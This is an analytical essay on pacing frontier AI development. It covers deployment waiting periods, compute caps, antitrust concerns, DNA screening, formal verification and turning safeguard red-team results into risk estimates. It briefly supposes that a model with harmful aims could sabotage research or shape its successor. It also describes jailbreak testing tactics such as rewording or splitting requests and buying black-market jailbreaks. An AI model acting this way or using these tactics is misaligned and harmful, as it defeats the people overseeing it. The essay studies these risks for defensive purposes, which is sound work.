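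Filters on customers don't address the risk from automated AI research, because the user is the company itself. A classifier would also have nothing to flag, since a suggestion for training the next model more efficiently is a good answer. The danger comes from how quickly thousands of such answers could produce a much stronger model, so mitigations for this risk have to limit the speed of the whole process.

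The extreme case is full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei points out that companies have for years used models for routine tasks such as writing code to filter data, so a rule has to set a limit somewhere between ordinary help and full automation. Anthropic has chosen a waiting period, which it calls an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

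The AI Futures Project's simulation suggests that such waits would have a moderate effect. In the table, the first two columns of results are Lifland's medians. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same group's simulation to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Length of wait | AI that equals the top human AI researchers | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
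|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

A repeated wait can gain more time than its own length because each delayed model delays its successors. But research never stops, because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The figures are also very uncertain. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". The two sets of results look consistent, but they come from the same simulation, so this is weak confirmation.

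These delays are short by Amodei's own standard. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) held that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A 60-day wait is much shorter than that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher about the 14 days, comparing them to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

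Waiting also gives staff time to test a new model before it can cause damage, a benefit these dates don't reflect. A model with harmful aims might sabotage the company's research or shape the next model to share those aims. Two weeks is enough for many tests, but some problems appear only over long tasks or when many agents work together, as they did at OpenAI.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how an auditor could check compliance. The company would send the auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights of one version of the model. For a fixed number of days after that, perhaps 10 at first and eventually 90, it could test this version or train it further but not use it for anything else. The rule would apply as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait,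 so a company could not escape by improving a model in small steps. The proposal deliberately allows the company to keep training later versions in the meantime. If it had to stop, it would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

### Limits on research computing

Governments could also restrict the computing power that companies use for research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, list four options, roughly in order of difficulty:

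- Stop companies from improving their models' capabilities at all for a limited time.
- Require them to spend, for example, 70% of their computing on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish.
- Let them use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Set a maximum level of risk for each company and have independent assessors judge whether it stays below it.

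The second option would leave 5% of a company's computing for everything else. The third option's nine months is almost 20 times Anthropic's 14 days. For the fourth, Lifland and colleagues give the example of keeping existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) below 1% a month. A company that stayed just under that limit would still create a risk of about 11% over a year, so a lasting rule would need a much lower limit.

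*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) has since developed a version of the second option. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and a cap would limit the share used for capability research. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, this share falls from 64% to 19%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving AI) by a year. They consider a year insufficient and want governments to use it to negotiate a more durable agreement.

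A cap on R&D computing slows research immediately, whereas a deployment lag helps more in the long term. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would therefore ideally combine the two, but would slightly prefer the cap if they had to choose. Amodei is open to limits on computing but prefers to block training and deployment until safeguards have caught up, because this rewards companies for building safer technology. A cap gives careful and careless companies the same allowance. But an auditor can measure computing far more reliably than anyone can judge whether a model is safe, so a cap is more practical for now.

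These proposals all treat time as the scarce resource, whereas Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers where a company should get more computing power for safety research. The company can take it from customers, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, or from capability research, which postpones them. In Gan's economic model, taking computing power from customers and using it early reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting assumption. The best rule that also takes computing power from capability research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point.

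If Gan is right, delay adds little once a company has put enough computing into safety early on. But this result depends on how much safety knowledge a given amount of computing produces, which nobody knows well. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI helping with the safety research, so on his view a developer can't make up for a lack of time with more computing.

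### From voluntary delay to law

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed.

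The employees asked only for the option of a slowdown. They argued that every company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. Lifland and colleagues replied a week later that the US government could already, with almost no preparation, require American companies to slow down. Both claims are plausible. A government can order a crude halt at home fairly quickly, but an international agreement needs ways for each side to check on the other, and these are much harder to build.

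Amodei's proposals for legislation go further than the letter. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and allow outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block any training run, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, and an agency could extend the 60 to 90 day wait substantially. Unlike rules that start at release, these would cover models that only employees use. Lifland expects bitter arguments over what counts as unacceptable because the science of risk assessment is immature, but would still give the government this power because companies can't fairly weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

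Amodei considers a general pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, whereas Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States can slow down and stay ahead because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which will matter more as AI does more of the work. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy or steal. These arguments suggest that a country with a lead of 6 to 12 months could delay by a few months and stay ahead. They are much less convincing for a pause of several years without an agreement, as Lifland also recognises.

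### Antitrust and regulatory capture

Companies could try agreeing among themselves to wait, but antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

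The law does not prevent a company from delaying on its own, as Anthropic did in November. Promising to wait if a rival also waits is legally risky, though it would do the most to relieve competitive pressure. A statutory waiting period would avoid this risk because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. Companies are also generally free to ask for the same law. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails, which was legally safer than privately agreeing with Anthropic on a release date.

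Asking for a law also draws accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Karpf (2026) raises a related concern in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the AI industry should not police itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A company in the lead may benefit from rules that slow everyone down.

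Part of Amodei's answer is in the details of the plan. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new rules. An industry writing rules to suit itself would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. The waiting period should also burden the leading company most, because it has the best new model to set aside. Smaller developers might still find the testing and audits harder to afford than Anthropic would. Karpf's concern applies most directly to the choices that a law would leave open, such as how long the wait lasts and which models count as significantly more capable, and Anthropic should not make them.

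## Defences outside the AI company

Delaying a dangerous model gives people outside the AI company time to prepare, for example by making the harmful act itself harder. A company that makes synthetic DNA can refuse an order for a dangerous sequence whether the design came from a jailbroken Claude, a stolen model or an open-weight one. Likewise, a model can't exploit a software flaw that the system's owner has already fixed.

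The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls such measures societal safeguards. One argument for them is that training a model with a given ability gets cheaper over time, so other developers will eventually offer the same ability, perhaps without safeguards. Societal safeguards also add to defence in depth, since a jailbreak that gets past both a model and its classifier has no effect on a DNA company's software.

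Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. This is only partly reassuring, because although criminals may be slow to take up new abilities, the hospitals and water companies that have to defend themselves may be slow too.

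Microsoft wants governments and industry to use the time between a frontier AI breakthrough and its wider spread to strengthen the systems that attackers could target. That time is short if open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. DNA screening and software repair show how much defenders can do in that time.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order DNA from companies that manufacture the requested sequence and ship it to them. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes this synthesis step as a key choke point because it turns a digital design into physical material.

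A careful DNA synthesis company uses software to compare each ordered sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous organisms, and it can block an order that matches. It also verifies who the customer is, whether they belong to a real institution and what research they say they are doing. It needs both checks because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a gene that the company should not send to an anonymous buyer.

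The main weakness of screening is incomplete coverage. In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that no law required screening and that some companies therefore did not screen all their orders. Standards for checking customers vary between countries, and a buyer may use stolen credentials or a shell company. In December 2026, Microsoft was still calling for stronger screening of customers and sequences.

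Gaps in DNA screening matter more than they may seem to, because an attacker can choose where to buy. Suppose nine in ten DNA companies screen their orders, and their software catches 97% of dangerous ones. An attacker who picked a company at random would fail about 87% of the time, but one who knew which company didn't screen could avoid screening entirely. Requiring the tenth company to screen would therefore probably do more good than improving the software at the other nine. The requirement would have to apply in most countries that sell DNA, or the attacker could order from abroad.

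Screening also doesn't stop someone who already has a pathogen, so the Forum lists other measures, such as checking who buys specialised equipment and vetting the staff of high-security laboratories. It also suggests licences or audits for "cloud labs", automated labs that run experiments for remote customers. Each measure makes a different step of an attack harder, whichever AI model the attacker used.

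### Testing the software against AI-redesigned proteins

Screening software was built to recognise known threats, but AI protein design tools can produce versions of a protein whose sequences look unfamiliar. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether the software would still catch these versions. Microsoft led the study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, which appeared in *Science*. Four commercial DNA companies took part, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page on co-author Eric Horvitz's website.

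A team generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on a computer, WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reported. Thousands got past biosecurity screening software. The team then worked with the software's providers to update their databases and adjust their programs. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec.

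Detection improved, but it is hard to say by how much. "Thousands" is a count of misses among all the variants, whereas 97% is the detection rate for the most dangerous ones, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The remaining 3% may also overstate the danger, because a protein that evades the software but doesn't work is harmless. The variants existed only as computer predictions, and the study did not establish how the resulting proteins would behave.

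Proteins that resemble nothing in the databases are a harder problem. Better comparison with known threats will not solve it, because the software would have to predict what an unfamiliar protein does. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that supplies journalists with scientific comment, called predicting future synthetic proteins of concern a significant challenge.

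Even so, the study is a good model for cooperation between an AI company and the people who run a defence. The team used AI to find the weakness, worked privately with the companies that could repair it, and published after those companies had deployed the fix. This was practical partly because relatively few providers needed to update their software. Fixes for other software usually have to reach far more owners, many of whom can't install them quickly.

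### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Defenders who repair flaws one at a time don't know how many remain. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a program has a stated property, such as never crashing, for every input of a certain kind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs that Claude wrote, in a collaboration with Theorem, for 123 open-source libraries (collections of ready-made code that other programs use).

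Programmers commonly test these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. An input of just 16 bytes can take about 3.4 × 10^38 values, and a computer trying a billion a second for a year would test roughly one in 10^22 of them.

Anthropic and Theorem took fuzz tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz project and turned their expected results into precise mathematical statements. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that, for each of 239 tests, the compiled program will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory-safety error. Memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, may let an attacker run their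 own code.

Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified them. Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, because Rocq rejects any proof with an invalid step. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs that made the statement false.

The work took a few weeks, whereas experts had needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. This comparison somewhat overstates Claude's achievement because the seL4 proof establishes much more. It shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, while a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers or let in someone with the wrong password.

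The guarantee also covers only the functions that those 239 tests call, in programs that do one thing at a time, under a mathematical model of Linux and of a type of chip called RISC-V. Most servers and phones use other chips, for which a compiler produces different instructions. Where Claude had to patch a library, the proof applies only to the patched version, so users are no safer until they install it.

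A valid proof can also be useless if the formal statement it proves does not match the original claim. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that specialises in verification, gives an example from a test of AI models that translate mathematics into formal statements. The test included the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, when the right answer is 45. One model translated the step but added the assumption that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

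The same thing can happen with software if a model writes both the proof and the description of what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements passed the technical check but only 60.5% matched the intended meaning. Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this problem by taking their statements from existing tests and proving them about the compiled program rather than Claude's summary of it. People still have to check that the models of the chip and Linux are right.

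There can also be errors in whatever the proof assumes. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program. The fuzzing exposed a memory error in the software the program ran on, which the proof did not cover.

Google DeepMind has shown that the method can prove more demanding properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved that the code behind the messaging app Signal has several security properties, including that it authenticates the people communicating. The proof covers the unmodified code, compiled for a type of chip common in phones. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer checks. The proof relies on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust and so need to check themselves, or about one for every 250 lines the computer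 checks. That is still a lot of reading, but much more manageable than reading the whole proof.

AI has made proofs much cheaper, but other obstacles remain. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that old programming languages such as COBOL may lack the precise definitions that a proof needs, and that people may not adopt verified code even when it exists. In the near future, most software will still depend on people finding and fixing its flaws in time.

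### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026, it had two critical flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Both were memory-safety errors, so a proof of the kind Anthropic and Theorem produced would have exposed them if it had covered the affected code.

Tredger (2026), in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, reports that researchers had suspected a weakness as early as 2024 but could not work out how to exploit it. Security firms later used AI to work this out. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for through its Patch the Planet initiative. Google's security company Wiz independently found the flaws a few weeks later, using models from Google and OpenAI.

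The plan was to keep the flaws secret until a fix was ready, but word leaked. For about two days, people knew that much of the web had a serious flaw and could not yet repair it. The cybersecurity agencies of the European Union and Britain advised organisations to take affected systems offline. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down some supporting services until it could patch them safely (EconoTimes, *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research*, 2026). The BBC temporarily limited access to its site. PHP released the fixes on October 21, at least seven weeks after Calif discovered the flaws.

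By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. The shutdowns and hurried patching may have prevented mass attacks, so their absence doesn't settle the question.

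OpenAI treated the episode as evidence that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. That is fair, since defenders found these flaws first, as far as anyone knows. But Calif used only generally available models, and a second team found the same flaws within weeks, so a criminal group could plausibly have found them too. Calif thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Restricting the strongest cyber models to vetted users would not have kept an experienced attacker from finding these flaws.

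Finding the flaws sooner would have helped only if the fix had reached websites sooner. After a leak or a patch, attackers may need only hours to write an exploit, while each of millions of sites has to install the update or have a hosting company do it. The fixes were for PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5, so sites on older versions would probably have had to upgrade first and risk breaking something. For a flaw this widespread, automatic updates and a rehearsed plan for the first day may help more than another model that finds bugs.

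### Flaws waiting for repair

PHP's flaws got urgent attention, but most flaws have to wait for review. By October, Anthropic's models had produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in important software projects, and people had been able to review only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Some candidates may be false alarms, so somebody has to check them before passing them to maintainers.

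Repairs had started slowly in the spring. By May 22, maintainers had released 97 fixes for 1,596 reports of all severities, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The security expert Schneier found it odd that almost none of the flaws had been patched and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026).

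Anthropic has a good reason for some of this secrecy, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. It has since partly answered the criticism by posting a hash of each finding on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The hash reveals nothing about the flaw. Anthropic publishes the details once the period for private repair has ended, and anyone can then check them against the hash to confirm that Anthropic recorded the flaw when it says it did. The dashboard's November update also lowered three totals, partly because many reported flaws were duplicates, so the early counts somewhat overstated both the discoveries and the backlog.

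The new scanning service is free and voluntary for open-source projects. Letting maintainers choose is sensible, because a project that can't keep up with reports can decline more of them. But the projects with the fewest people are then the least likely to join, and many of them may need help the most.

### What developers can contribute and who else must act

AI developers can supply tools, money and information to the people who run these defences, but they can't run most of the defences themselves.

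| Defence | What an AI developer can contribute | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Better screening software and warnings about new kinds of misuse | DNA companies, and governments that could require screening |
| Checking buyers of laboratory equipment | Help with methods for verifying identity | Sellers of equipment |
| Repairing software | Free scans, tested patches and money for maintainers | Maintainers, and everyone who runs the software |
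| Proving software correct | Proofs, and the computing power to produce them | Maintainers who adopt the verified code and keep the proofs up to date |

OpenAI has made the largest financial commitment, $1 billion in subsidised access to its Daybreak programme for defenders with few resources. The subsidy costs OpenAI less than $1 billion in cash would, because it is a discount on the company's own product. It also doesn't cover the wages of engineers who install updates at places such as small hospitals. Funding the PHP audit was a more targeted contribution, and paying maintainers to review and repair flaws would be another.

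Information may be the most valuable thing an AI developer can contribute to defences against biological misuse. A developer might notice a user asking worrying questions about a pathogen, and a DNA synthesis company might notice an odd order from the same person. Neither would be alarming alone. The Frontier Model Forum proposes secure channels for sharing such warnings, but notes that privacy law and commercial secrecy make this difficult. Most people whose questions set off a biology classifier are harmless, so a developer that passed on every alert would expose many innocent researchers and overwhelm the synthesis companies. It would do better to share new methods of misuse freely, but users' names only when there is strong evidence.

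Governments have to take the measures that companies can't, such as making screening compulsory, funding repairs to critical open-source software and requiring companies to report serious incidents. Microsoft asks them to keep this reporting requirement separate from the sharing of near misses and newly found vulnerabilities, and to protect that sharing by law. The separation is useful because a company that fears punishment will share fewer early warnings. Microsoft also wants governments to prepare recovery plans and practise for severe incidents, since some attacks will succeed however good the other defences are.

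### The danger of excusing weaker safeguards

An AI company could cite DNA screening or faster patching as a reason to loosen its own filters. This has some logic, because if every DNA company screened its orders well, a model's help with designing a sequence would be less dangerous, and a filter that blocks legitimate virology would be harder to justify.

Relying on outside defences instead of a filter would save the developer money at other people's expense. A filter uses computing power and drives away some customers. Without it, DNA companies, volunteer software maintainers and hospitals would have to do more work to keep people equally safe, although they didn't create the danger and don't share in the profits. The developer would also depend on defences it doesn't control. It can test its own classifier much faster than it can find out whether a DNA company on another continent is checking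 its orders.

The Forum presents societal safeguards as a complement to technical ones, though its members would benefit from an excuse to rely on them instead. A developer could make its use of outside defences easier to check by counting one in its risk assessment only when it has evidence of the defence's coverage and performance. The 97% detection rate would not be enough by itself, because it applies to updated software in a trial, not to every company that sells DNA.

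A developer's safeguards are most useful while few others have an equally capable model, which is also when outside defences are least ready. As similar open-weight models appear, those safeguards protect less, and society has to depend more on screening and repair. A company that loosened its filters because better outside defences were on the way would therefore be loosening them when they matter most.

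## Turning safeguard tests into an estimate of risk

To count a filter or DNA screening in a risk assessment, a developer has to estimate how much harm the measure prevents. Test results alone don't provide that estimate. For example, testers found very few serious vulnerabilities in Anthropic's newer filters, but that gives little idea of how many more people would succeed in making a weapon once the model was on sale.

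*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could estimate risk from tests of its safeguards. The developer sells an AI assistant that, without safeguards, would meaningfully help someone planning large-scale harm. It wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm per year, measured for example in deaths or financial damage. The result is a safety case, a kind of structured argument that OpenAI has since proposed for training runs.

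The proposal builds on *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Under these principles, a developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against which attackers, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is enough. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or review it. The final decision was the hardest part to put into practice. The Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that a developer still needed to know what to measure and what result would be good enough for a given level of risk.

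### Stating the threat

A company's policy might forbid users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks. The institute recommends turning this into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such attacks, and specifying which attackers the requirement covers. Clymer and colleagues consider novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

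Such a narrow definition makes an estimate possible, but the developer must then argue separately that its model adds no serious risk in other ways, such as by helping a trained virologist. Few companies are ready to make that argument. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Experts then write a set of requests that a novice would need the model to answer. This is easier for a single route to a particular weapon than for cyberattacks, which can be carried out in many ways. For a broad category like cyberattacks, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a harmful task that is unusually easy or close to harmless work. If testers can't get the model to help with that task, they probably can't get its help with others in the category.

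### Measuring the attackers' effort

A red team tries to get the requests answered, and a grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the unguarded model's answer. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards. This curve is more useful than a success rate because a safeguard that everyone eventually gets past can still be valuable if doing so takes months.

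The testers should have every advantage a novice might have. They may reword requests, split them up, start with the easiest ones, use other AI models, and buy jailbreaks on the black market. Contractors earn a wage plus a bonus for beating the safeguards, and the developer drops those who do much worse than their peers. The developer also runs a bug bounty, a public programme that pays outsiders only when they succeed. No tester should own shares in the developer, because a shareholder profits if the model passes.

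The developer tests account bans separately because repeatedly banning its testers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A different team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts estimate how much easier this would be for someone willing to break the law.

The hypothetical developer updates its filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A novice can act on only a few answers a day, but a tester with a new jailbreak could get answers to the whole set of requests before the next update. During the test, the developer therefore updates the filters every 24 hours or after every three answered requests, whichever comes first.

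### From effort to uplift

The model assumes that safeguards work by costing attackers time. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model makes Q requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here p is the probability of success after the number of days in brackets. In an invented example, a novice needs to make 60 requests and makes one a day, which takes 60 days without safeguards. If the red team's results imply that jailbreaking adds 120 days, the novice needs 180 days to make the same progress. If half of all novices would keep going for 60 days but only one in 20 would for 180, the safeguards would prevent most of the harm, even though a patient attacker could still get every answer.

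Experts estimate how long people would persist and how likely they are to succeed after a given time, with and without the model. The developer averages the chance of success over those different lengths of time and calculates:

expected annual harm = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The uplift is the expected harm with the guarded model minus the expected harm with no model. If getting past the safeguards takes more time than the model would save, a sensible attacker does without the model, and the uplift is zero.

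### An invented example with two safeguards

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a certain kind of attack. Without AI, 20 of them succeed. With an unguarded model, 50 succeed, so the model adds 30. The table shows how many of those 30 additional successes remain with different safeguards.

| Safeguards | Additional successes |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| A filter that removes 90% of the uplift | 3 |
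| A better filter that removes 95% | 1.5 |
| The 90% filter, plus an independent measure that removes 60% of what remains | 1.2 |
| The 90% filter, plus another 90% safeguard that fails independently | 0.3 |
| The 90% filter, plus another 90% safeguard that the same attacks beat | 3 |

If the developer tolerates at most one additional success, it can release the model with two independent safeguards but not with two that share a weakness. Testing each safeguard alone would not reveal the difference, because each removes 90% of the uplift in either case. Even if only half of the attacks that beat the filter automatically beat the other safeguard too, 1.65 additional successes remain, which is over the limit.

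A developer choosing its next mitigation should therefore consider why its existing ones fail. In the example, a fairly poor measure that stops 60% of what gets past the filter reduces risk more than halving the filter's failures would, provided the two fail for different reasons. A check on laboratory purchases might meet that condition, but another classifier trained on the same examples probably would not.

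Shared failures are a familiar problem in safety engineering. IAPS's *Response to NIST RFI Feb 2024* (2024), advice from a think tank to the US standards agency, warned that a common cause could defeat several layers of defense at once. Anthropic later had such a failure when one setting switched off both blocking and logging on its contractors' platforms. Theft of the model weights is another common cause.

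Developers in the Frontier Model Forum test their mitigations both individually and together. Combined tests are more realistic, but individual tests make it easier to see which part failed. With little extra effort, developers could also try every attack that beats one safeguard on all the others. This would directly measure how often the same attack beats more than one safeguard. Many arguments for defence in depth rest on the untested assumption that this is rare.

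Safeguards on the model can't stop the 20 people who succeed without AI, but measures outside the company might stop some of them as well. Clymer and colleagues' formula can represent these outside measures as a lower chance of success or less damage per success, so a developer could use it to compare spending on its own filter with spending on DNA screening.

### Keeping the estimate up to date

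Far more people attack a released model than work on any red team, and one of them may publish a jailbreak that novices can copy. In the example safety case, the red team therefore keeps working after release, and the developer keeps updating its risk estimate. If the estimate is going to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is short enough by simulating a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards while novices were at different stages of their attempts. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit because the novices still had a lot of work to do. But the one-month period is arbitrary, and they acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to cases where someone can cause serious harm quickly or with only a few requests. A month's notice would be no use against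 an attack as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's break-in to a test network.

A bug bounty is a fairly cheap way to keep testing safeguards, since the company pays mainly for results. Bounty hunters may still get a better price for a jailbreak elsewhere, so the hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever a novice might be able to afford them. The AI Security Institute has worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting the software industry's system for reporting vulnerabilities, which would help people who find a jailbreak by accident and don't know whom to tell.

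BioTIER's repeated tests showed that developers also change their own safeguards, so risk should be estimated again after every significant change to a filter, even if no one has reported an attack.

### Who has used such methods

Google DeepMind had already planned to write safety cases for misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability from cases showing that the mitigations control it. A month after Clymer and colleagues published their example, the Frontier Model Forum reported that some developers and outside researchers had "begun exploring" ways to turn safeguard tests into estimates of residual risk.

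Anthropic has used part of the idea. It set a measurable standard for its filters, a planning limit on how often a universal jailbreak could be public, but described the remaining risk only in words. No developer appears to have published the whole calculation, from red-team hours to expected harm, for a model it sells.

Researchers have gone further with cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from an estimate of the damage attackers do with little or no AI. Experts then estimate how results on particular benchmarks would change each part of the calculation, such as the number of attackers or their chance of success. A computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and combines them to give a range for the total risk.

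*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tentatively estimates that the AI of the time increased risk in seven of nine attack scenarios. The increase came from several factors, including more attempts and more damage per attack, and AI did not consistently help either skilled or unskilled attackers more. These estimates cover the risk that AI adds, so a developer would still have to combine them with red-team results to find out how much its safeguards reduce that risk.

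### How far to trust the numbers

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Errors in the inputs multiply, so if the estimates of attempts, damage and success are each three times too low, the final figure is 27 times too low. A developer that wants to launch can also choose the end of each range that makes the risk look lower, without obviously lying.

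A developer can compare safeguards more reliably than it can estimate total risk. The number of attempts and the damage per success are the same whichever filter it uses, so they cancel out when it compares the share of the uplift each filter removes. A company that doesn't know whether ten or 1,000 people will attempt an attack can still learn that one filter prevents twice as much harm as another, but not whether either is safe enough.

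Mass-casualty attacks are too rare for anyone to check the predicted number against experience. The inputs are also hard to get, because laboratory trials with novices are small and cover only part of what an attacker would have to do. Small samples also limit what a red team can show. If 100 testers all fail to find a universal jailbreak, the share of equally skilled people who would succeed could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, or 150 people out of 5,000.

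The estimate also relies on the testers being at least as good as the attackers. This is plausible when the attackers are novices, because Clymer and colleagues hire professionals and give them more freedom than a novice would have, but it is doubtful when the attackers are states. IAPS wanted testing to include realistic simulations of well-resourced, persistent and highly motivated adversaries, but few testing budgets would cover a year's work by a large team. Automated systems for finding jailbreaks, such as Anthropic's, may narrow the gap, though capable attackers could build similar systems.

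Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their simplifying assumptions are wrong. For example, they treat each attempt as independent, although attackers share tricks, and they assume that the model affects risk only by saving time, although it might also let someone do what they could never have done alone. They want developers to compensate by choosing pessimistic values. But doing this for every input would produce constant false alarms, which burden the company and may lead it to ignore the results.

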